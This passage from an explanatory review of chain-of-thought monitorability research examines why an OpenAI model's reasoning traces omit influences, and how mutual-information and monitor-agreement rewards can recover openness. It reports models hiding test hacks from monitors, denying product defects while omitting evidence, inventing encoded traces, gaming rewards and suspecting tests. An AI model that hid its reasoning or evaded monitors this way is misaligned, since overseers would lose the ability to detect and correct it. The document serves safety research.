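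The ordinary tests partly support this. A model that can do more in its activations needs to write less, and shorter traces account for most of the measured decline. But this doesn't explain why Astra left a patient's influence out of traces as long as Sol's.

Astra's control over its trace also increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in previous models. A more intelligent model might learn more control from the same training, but the increase could equally come from a change in what the training rewarded. OpenAI's later study of training stages found that several stages can contribute. The correlation across a few generations of models can't show which explanation is right, because the models' size, data and training all changed together.

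Critics also think the jump from earlier models is too large to come from intelligence alone. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is slightly more than three doublings, and Sol and Astra came out about two months apart. One critic thought Astra's general abilities would have put it at 5 to 9 minutes. However, release dates are a poor measure of the underlying trend, because a developer may spend many months preparing a stronger base model whose improvements then appear all at once. Contamination could also have exaggerated the jump.

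If OpenAI is right, other developers will probably see the same decline in monitorability as their models improve, even if they make no mistakes. But if a particular training choice caused much of the decline, OpenAI could reverse that choice.

### Recurrent depth

Recurrent depth was the choice that attracted the most attention. A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. For example, a model with 60 layers that runs the middle 40 twice does the equivalent of 100 layers of computation. This adds no parameters, but lets the model do more steps that build on each other without writing them down.

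Press reports around the launch said Astra used recurrent depth. Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that monitorability was declining, but said the reasons did not depend on architecture.

His figure limits how much recurrent depth could explain. If it also applies to Sol, Astra could be at most four times as deep as Sol, with Sol at half of GPT-4's depth and Astra at twice GPT-4's depth. The institute's estimate rose by a factor of 8.6. If the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning grew in proportion to depth, depth would explain at most a fourfold increase, and the rest would need another explanation.

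But what a model can do without writing may not grow in proportion to its depth. Suppose many problems require 15 dependent steps. A model that can do 10 steps fails them all, and one that can do 20 may solve them all, so doubling the depth could produce a much larger jump in results. Pachocki's figure makes an enormous architectural effect less likely but doesn't rule out a substantial one. OpenAI also says it is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the change in controllability, but architecture could still have affected what Astra can do without writing.

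Critics worry about recurrent depth, even if it contributed little to Astra's results, because a developer can increase the number of repetitions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research fears that companies will extend the technique until models do almost all their reasoning in their activations. The strongest argument for monitoring chains of thought, that models need to write out long reasoning, would then no longer hold.

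### Training environments and undetected pressure

Pachocki has also pointed to OpenAI's training environments, where models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and a model that learns to leave awkward remarks out of them may also leave such remarks out of its trace, as in the MATS team's experiments on feedback spillover. OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that Astra's traces were under no significant direct grading pressure, but that doesn't rule out spillover.

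Rewards for using fewer tokens could have a similar effect. In the sabotage tests, Astra used fewer reasoning tokens than Sol at every effort setting above zero, possibly because it needed less reasoning or because its training favoured brevity. Training data may also matter. More recent text contains more discussion of how AI companies monitor their models, and Haskins and colleagues found that training on documents about monitoring could make models reveal less.

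OpenAI might also have graded some of GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought during training without noticing, as it and Anthropic did with earlier models. OpenAI scans for this mistake automatically, which makes large-scale accidental grading less likely.

Critics note that the largest declines occurred on tests such as destructive actions and secret side tasks, where an honest trace could count against the model. Pressure to avoid suspicious reasoning would produce this pattern, but so could a greater ability to act without writing out the reasoning first. Many of these actions are easy, and the decline on secret side tasks mostly disappeared when traces of equal length were compared. The declines on destructive actions and patients' opinions remained, so they are better evidence that Astra's tendency to disclose has changed.

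### Evidence that would separate the explanations

OpenAI could test the explanations by changing one part of development at a time.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger base model | Give identical reinforcement learning to base models of similar architecture but different ability | The stronger model becomes less monitorable despite the same later training |
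| Recurrent depth | Train matched models with and without repeated layers | The model with repeated layers is less monitorable when both solve equally many tasks |
| Supervised messages | Train one copy with rewards on its messages and another without them | Only the first copy leaves more influences out of its trace |
| Pressure to be brief | Vary the reward for short responses | The gap shrinks when that reward is weaker |
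| Hidden grading of traces | Change only the trace in finished attempts and score them again | Rewards change by more than their normal random variation |

The causes may also reinforce one another. A slightly deeper model could learn to solve more tasks without writing out its reasoning, and a reward for brevity could then make it do so more often. Removing either cause might restore most of the lost monitorability, so the effects measured in separate experiments might not add up to the total decline. OpenAI would therefore have to test some of the changes together as well as separately.

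Repeating a frontier training run for every row would be extremely expensive, but OpenAI could start by measuring g-mean² at equal trace lengths on Astra's existing checkpoints from throughout reinforcement learning. If the score fell steadily, changes in the rewards or environments would become more likely causes. If it was already low when the model first wrote useful traces and then stayed level, the base model, its architecture or the examples used to prepare it for reinforcement learning would be more likely causes.

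## Training models to be easier to monitor

Developers can try to train a model to write a more informative chain of thought, but rewarding it for seeming open may produce a chain of thought that only seems open. Researchers published two methods for avoiding this problem in October 2026. One rewards a chain of thought for helping to predict what the model does next, without anyone judging its content. The other has a second model check whether the chain of thought gives the reason for the answer, and checks the answer separately.

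### Information shared by the trace and the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues build their reward on mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt X, a trace Z and an output O:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An even choice between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome known in advance has an entropy of 0. The first term is a reader's uncertainty about the output after seeing only the prompt, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after the reader has also seen the trace.

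Suppose a model cheats in half of its attempts at a programming task, and the reader wants to know only whether it cheated.

| What the model writes | Uncertainty left after reading | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Every trace reads like honest work | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half the traces mention cheating; the model cheats after 90% of these and 10% of the others | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| The trace mentions cheating exactly when the model cheats | 0 bits | 1 bit |

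An innocent-looking trace does not raise the mutual information score if it precedes both honest work and cheating, because a reader cannot use it to tell them apart. However, mutual information does not depend on what the words mean, so a model that announced a hack before every honest solution and an honest solution before every hack would also score 1 bit.

### A reward without labels or a monitor

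The method has the model attempt each prompt several times, which the usual reinforcement learning algorithm does anyway. It then calculates how probable each output is after its own trace and after each of the other traces for that prompt. For output o_i, which followed trace z_i and is |o_i| tokens long, the reward is:

reward = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log of the average of π(o_i | x, z_k) over all n traces]

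Suppose the model answers a customer's question with the single token "no". The probability of "no" is 0.8 after the model's own trace, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other traces. The average over all four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the traces were so vague that "no" had a probability of 0.3 after each of them, the reward would be 0. If the model's own trace made "yes" more likely and pushed the probability of "no" below the average, the reward would be negative.

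Nobody has to label the answer as honest or dishonest. No monitor reads the trace either, so the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor would miss.

One of two refinements that Anwar and colleagues add is to cap the rewards within each group of attempts, so traces that are already informative don't drive the training. When the researchers trained on the average instead, monitorability was lower in all 12 comparisons.

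The second limits how much training can change the model's outputs after a given trace. Without this limit, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary phrases private meanings. The limit uses the χ² divergence to compare the new model's output probabilities with the starting model's after the same trace. It applies only to outputs, while the mutual-information reward changes only how the model writes its traces.

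A model can become easier to monitor either by continuing to cheat and writing about it in its chain of thought, or by switching to honest reasoning followed by honest work. The reward doesn't favour either, so the result depends on what the model tended to do before this training.

### Recovery after compression

The researchers first applied the method to GPT-OSS-120B after the length penalty had made its traces shorter and less complete. These are the results for the most heavily compressed model with the looser of two limits on its outputs:

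| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy before recovery | Accuracy after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56% | 80% | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42% | 82% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| AIME | 24% | 73% | 58.8% | 64.2% |

Monitorability here means the combined rating for coverage and legibility. The paper's abstract overstates the results for compressed traces when it says that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability across the three kinds of damaged model. For these traces, average recovery ranged from 11.5% to 78.9% over 12 combinations of test and training settings, and exceeded half in only six. The best result, on MMLU-Pro, kept only 35% of the token savings.

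Accuracy improved although the training did not reward correct answers, but it stayed below its level before compression.

### Recovery after training against a monitor

The second damaged model was the Qwen checkpoint that had learned to hide its hacks from a monitor. Anwar and colleagues continued training it with the new reward and removed the rewards for passing tests and satisfying the monitor.

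| Model | Attempts that hack | Genuine solutions | Hacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Recovery without the limit on outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Recovery with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, hacks that escaped the monitor fell from about 85% of all attempts to 17%, mostly because the model hacked less. The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining hacks, and its g-mean² score was only about 0.36. Without the limit, the score was higher, at about 0.44, but most of the programs the model wrote failed.

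In another test, the researchers gave the old, deceptive model reasoning traces from the recovered model and had it write the code. It solved 47.6% of the tasks, compared with 12.0% when it used its own traces and 48.2% for the recovered model. The old model could already write honest code when given reasoning that led to it, and the new training changed its behaviour by making it write that kind of reasoning.

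### Recovery after training on documents about monitoring

The third model was GPT-OSS-120B after training on Haskins and colleagues' documents, which taught it to deny product defects and omit the evidence from its reasoning trace. When asked whether a device had a privacy leak, the damaged model reasoned that no public advisory existed and answered no. The recovered model wrote that internal data confirmed the leak and answered yes.

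Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Undetected denials therefore fell from about 34% of these cases to under 2%. Detection also rose from 38.6% to 92.6% on questions that produced denials both before and after recovery, so a change in which questions prompted denials doesn't explain the rise.

The remaining deception varied a lot between runs. The denial rate had a standard error of 11 percentage points. Two hundred steps before the end of training, the rate was lower, at 14.1%. Without the limit on outputs, the model stopped denying defects altogether. The limit discourages arbitrary changes, but it may also preserve some of the deception when the starting model is deceptive.

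### Gains on undamaged models and their price

The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately damaged. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on three collections of harmful requests, then had two monitors read part of a trace and predict whether the response would be safe. The monitors' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points, but the highest result was only 74.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

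GPT-OSS-120B had less room to improve because its combined rating on GPQA-Diamond started at 3.79 out of 4. The rating rose only to 3.84, while the median trace grew 44%, from 881 to 1,269 tokens. Accuracy hardly changed, so the monitorability tax consisted of the extra tokens. With the tighter limit, the rating rose to 3.82 and traces grew by 9%.

Traces can also grow too long during training. When the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on questions of ethical judgement, its average trace on prompts with a cue favouring one answer grew from 35 sentences to 78 after 50 steps and 135 after 100. They chose to report the model from step 50 after seeing this growth, so its results may look better than if they had fixed the stopping point in advance.

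A less visible drawback would be the model gaining more control over its trace. The compressed GPT-OSS-120B followed instructions about its trace 6.1% of the time, adjusted for length. After recovery, it did so 6.0% of the time with the tighter limit and 7.0% with the looser one, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful increase.

### When the model invents a private code

Developers can also reward mutual information during ordinary reinforcement learning, to prevent damage to monitorability rather than repair it. In their earlier paper on information theory, Anwar and colleagues rewarded the model for mutual information as well as for completing the task and satisfying a monitor. The model gradually stopped hacking the Python tests and never started hacking the mathematics task, but it still did some hacking in the Lean task.

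The mutual-information reward can also encourage a private code, because the model itself calculates how well a trace predicts its output. A draft by Anwar and colleagues describes a test in which a small Qwen model had to solve equations while convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong. The reward did not yet include the limit on outputs that was added later. In one of five runs with this reward, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor. In three, it partly fooled the monitor, sometimes by writing mistakes in the trace and ignoring them in the answer. In the remaining run, it developed heavily encoded text.

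The encoded run had by far the highest mutual information, although a person could not follow its traces. It also solved few equations, which suggests that this model was too weak to reason well in encoded text. A more capable model might solve the equations while still writing traces that people can't read. Measuring how well a different model can predict the output from the trace would reduce this danger, because that model would not know the code, but the researchers have not developed this version of the measure.

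### Rewarding agreement between a monitor and an outcome check

A developer can use a monitor during training and reward the model when the monitor judges it correctly. MacDermott and colleagues tried this, with limited and inconsistent gains. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a reward based only on whether the monitor was right gives the model too little guidance on how to change its reasoning trace.

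Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, designed a more specific reward. They collected pairs of prompts that differed only by one addition, such as a suggested answer, a relevant medical finding, or an incentive to lie or to fail on purpose. During training, the model received the version with the addition. A fixed 122-billion-parameter Qwen model then judged from the answer alone whether the target behaviour had occurred, and from the trace alone whether the model being trained had cited the addition as its reason for that behaviour.

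| | Trace cites the addition as the reason | Trace does not |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour occurred | +4 | −2 |
| Target behaviour did not occur | −2 | 0 |

In OpenAI's experiment with a penalty on the reasoning trace, a hidden hack received more reward than an open one. Here, the model loses 2 points for following a hint silently and gains 4 for following it openly, so the reward encourages openness.

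This holds only if the check on the answer works. If a model deceives someone so subtly that the check misses it, the researchers' system records no target behaviour, so an open trace loses 2 points and a silent one loses nothing. If the check detects a share q of such cases and the monitor always notices an open trace, an open trace scores 6q − 2 on average and a silent one scores −2q. Openness therefore scores higher whenever q is above one quarter. Even if q averages above one quarter across many tasks, the model could learn to be open about behaviour that the check detects easily and silent about behaviour that it almost always misses.

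A model also gets the reward if it deceives or fails on purpose when the prompt encourages it, provided it admits doing so. It gets no reward for resisting the pressure, so a developer would have to check that the training doesn't make misbehaviour more common.

### Bounds on what the monitor really detects

Some runs with a hint would have produced the same answer without it. Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish a monitor's detection rate on all target answers from its causal recall, the rate on answers that the hint caused. Nobody can observe causal recall directly, because the same run can't happen both with and without the hint, but Fu and colleagues show that it must lie between two limits.

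Let p₁ be the rate of the target answer with the hint and p₀ the rate without it, where p₁ is higher. Let R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, and let D be the share of target answers in hinted runs that the monitor flags. Then:

(D + R − 1)/R ≤ causal recall ≤ D/R

The share of hint-caused answers that a monitor catches has a lower and an upper limit, both between 0 and 1. Suppose 80 of 100 runs choose option B with the hint, 20 of 100 choose it without the hint, and the monitor flags 48 of the 80. In the simplest case, the hint caused 60 of the B answers and the other 20 would have occurred anyway. If all 48 flags fall on the 60, the monitor caught 80% of them, which is the upper limit. If the monitor flagged all 20 of the others, it caught only 28 of the 60, which gives a lower limit of 47%. OpenAI's original method effectively reports the upper limit, so it can overstate what a monitor detects.

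### Results with monitors outside training

Fu and colleagues tested three models with three monitors that did not supply the training reward. They also tried two alternatives to reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, they guided a copy of the original model to explain how it had used or rejected the addition, then trained the model on the copy's responses without showing it the guidance. In on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own traces and the guided copy supplied a target probability for each token.

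The table shows the more conservative score, which is the lower limit on causal recall multiplied by the monitor's true negative rate on hinted runs. Each value is an average over the three monitors.

| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
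| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The cautious score rose in 26 of 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and the score based on the upper limit rose in all 27. Two of the monitors came from different model families than the Qwen judge used in training, so the models did not merely learn to satisfy that judge. Results on individual tasks were less consistent, and some scores fell considerably.

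However, both scores would miss one way of gaming the reward. A model could cite the hint whenever it gives the hinted answer, even when it would have given that answer anyway. It would earn 4 points each time. The monitor would flag every such answer, so D would equal 1 and both limits on causal recall would be 100%. To detect these false citations, researchers need cases where they know that the hint made no difference.

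Fu and colleagues did not test models that were trying to hide something. They also did not test whether the gains extend to misbehaviour that isn't suggested by something added to the prompt. Their results show that models can learn to be more open about what influences them, which is easier than making them reveal a plan they have a reason to conceal.

### Teaching models to admit reward hacks

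Turpin and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to reward hacking with verbalization fine-tuning, which trains a model to acknowledge when a cue that invites hacking has influenced its answer. According to Fu and colleagues, tests of the method mainly used new cues similar to those in training. It is therefore less clear whether a model that learned to admit following a leaked answer would also admit tampering with a test.

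Under the earlier model of training, in which each behaviour grows according to its reward, a learned habit of admitting hacks should last as long as later training doesn't penalise the admissions. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model admit 90% of its hacks. If later training rewards only outcomes, open and hidden hacks receive the same reward. Hacking may become much more common, but the model should still admit about 90% of it. If developers also subtract one point of reward for each admission, hidden hacks would overtake open ones after about 2.2 units of training.

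### Predicting the output without revealing the motive

A monitor can sometimes predict exactly what a model will do from its trace without learning why. Suppose a model recommends a drug because the patient mentioned liking it, but the trace justifies the choice on medical grounds. The recommendation is perfectly predictable from the trace, so the mutual-information reward doesn't encourage the model to mention the patient's opinion. GPT-6 Astra's traces left out patients' opinions in much this way.

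Anwar and colleagues' theory acknowledges part of this problem. If Y is the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats, the information in the trace divides into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

A trace helps a monitor only if it carries information about the behavior being monitored. A trace might reveal which of four equally likely designs a program will use, which is 2 bits of information, but nothing about whether the program cheats. Some mutual information between trace and output is therefore necessary for the trace to help a monitor, but not sufficient. A justification that the model makes up after settling on its answer can also share information with the output.

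The theory also assumes that Y depends only on the output and perhaps the prompt. Cheating on tests fits this assumption, but a motive often doesn't, because a model can give the same output for a good reason or a bad one. Even a perfect mutual information score would not guarantee that a monitor could tell the good reason from the bad one.

The experimental results are more favourable but mixed. In the product-defect task, the monitor could flag a trace only if the trace showed both that the model knew of the defect and that it planned to deny it. Detection rose to 93.1% under this strict rule, so recovery restored both the knowledge and the plan to the traces.

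In their draft, Anwar and colleagues also tested whether the reward makes a model mention that it suspects it is being tested. Qwen3-32B did so in 11.8% of its traces before training and in 28.1% after training with the strongest limit on its outputs. With the weakest limit, the rate fell to 7.2%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the training had revealed existing suspicions or changed how often the model had them.

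Fu and colleagues' method targets motives more directly, because its monitor looks for the reason as well as the plan. In one test, a product manager had to advertise an app that collects users' data, and the prompt warned that failing to promote privacy could hurt downloads and the manager's career. One Qwen model wrote that it must not put downloads ahead of honesty, then advertised privacy anyway. After training with any of the three methods, the model linked the privacy claim to the pressure for downloads or promotion, and all three monitors detected this every time.

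Fu and colleagues selected this example, and the motive was already in the prompt. A developer can train a model to report influences that the developer has planted, but can't write the same reward for a motive that nobody has thought of. The main advantage of mutual information is that the developer doesn't have to list possible motives in advance, but it rewards the model for revealing its motive only when that helps to predict the output.

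### Keeping the trace from graders

OpenAI's policy is to protect monitorability by hiding a model's reasoning traces from the automated graders that score its attempts during reinforcement learning. The traces thus remain what OpenAI calls a private space for the model.

Fu and colleagues' reinforcement learning would break this rule, because the reward depends on a grader that reads the trace. Their supervised fine-tuning doesn't reward the trace, but another model reads the example traces and filters out unclear ones, which still puts pressure on what the student learns to write. The mutual-information method doesn't use a grader that reads the trace for meaning, but it does optimise the trace directly, so a developer who wants no optimisation pressure on the trace would have to reject it too.

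Anwar and colleagues propose using their method as a separate stage, in addition to such protections. A developer could keep traces from graders during reinforcement learning and then train the finished model to make its traces more informative. The second step might repair damage that the first can't prevent, such as the effects of compression or the spillover from output rewards described in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. Anwar and colleagues have not tested whether the gains survive further training or pressure to evade a monitor, or whether the method works on stronger agents whose traces became less informative during ordinary development.

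A developer who adds this stage should keep the checkpoint from before it and compare the two models on tasks where they can reliably detect cheating without using the trace. If the new model's traces receive higher ratings but a monitor catches no more of its cheating, the extra training has only improved how the traces look.
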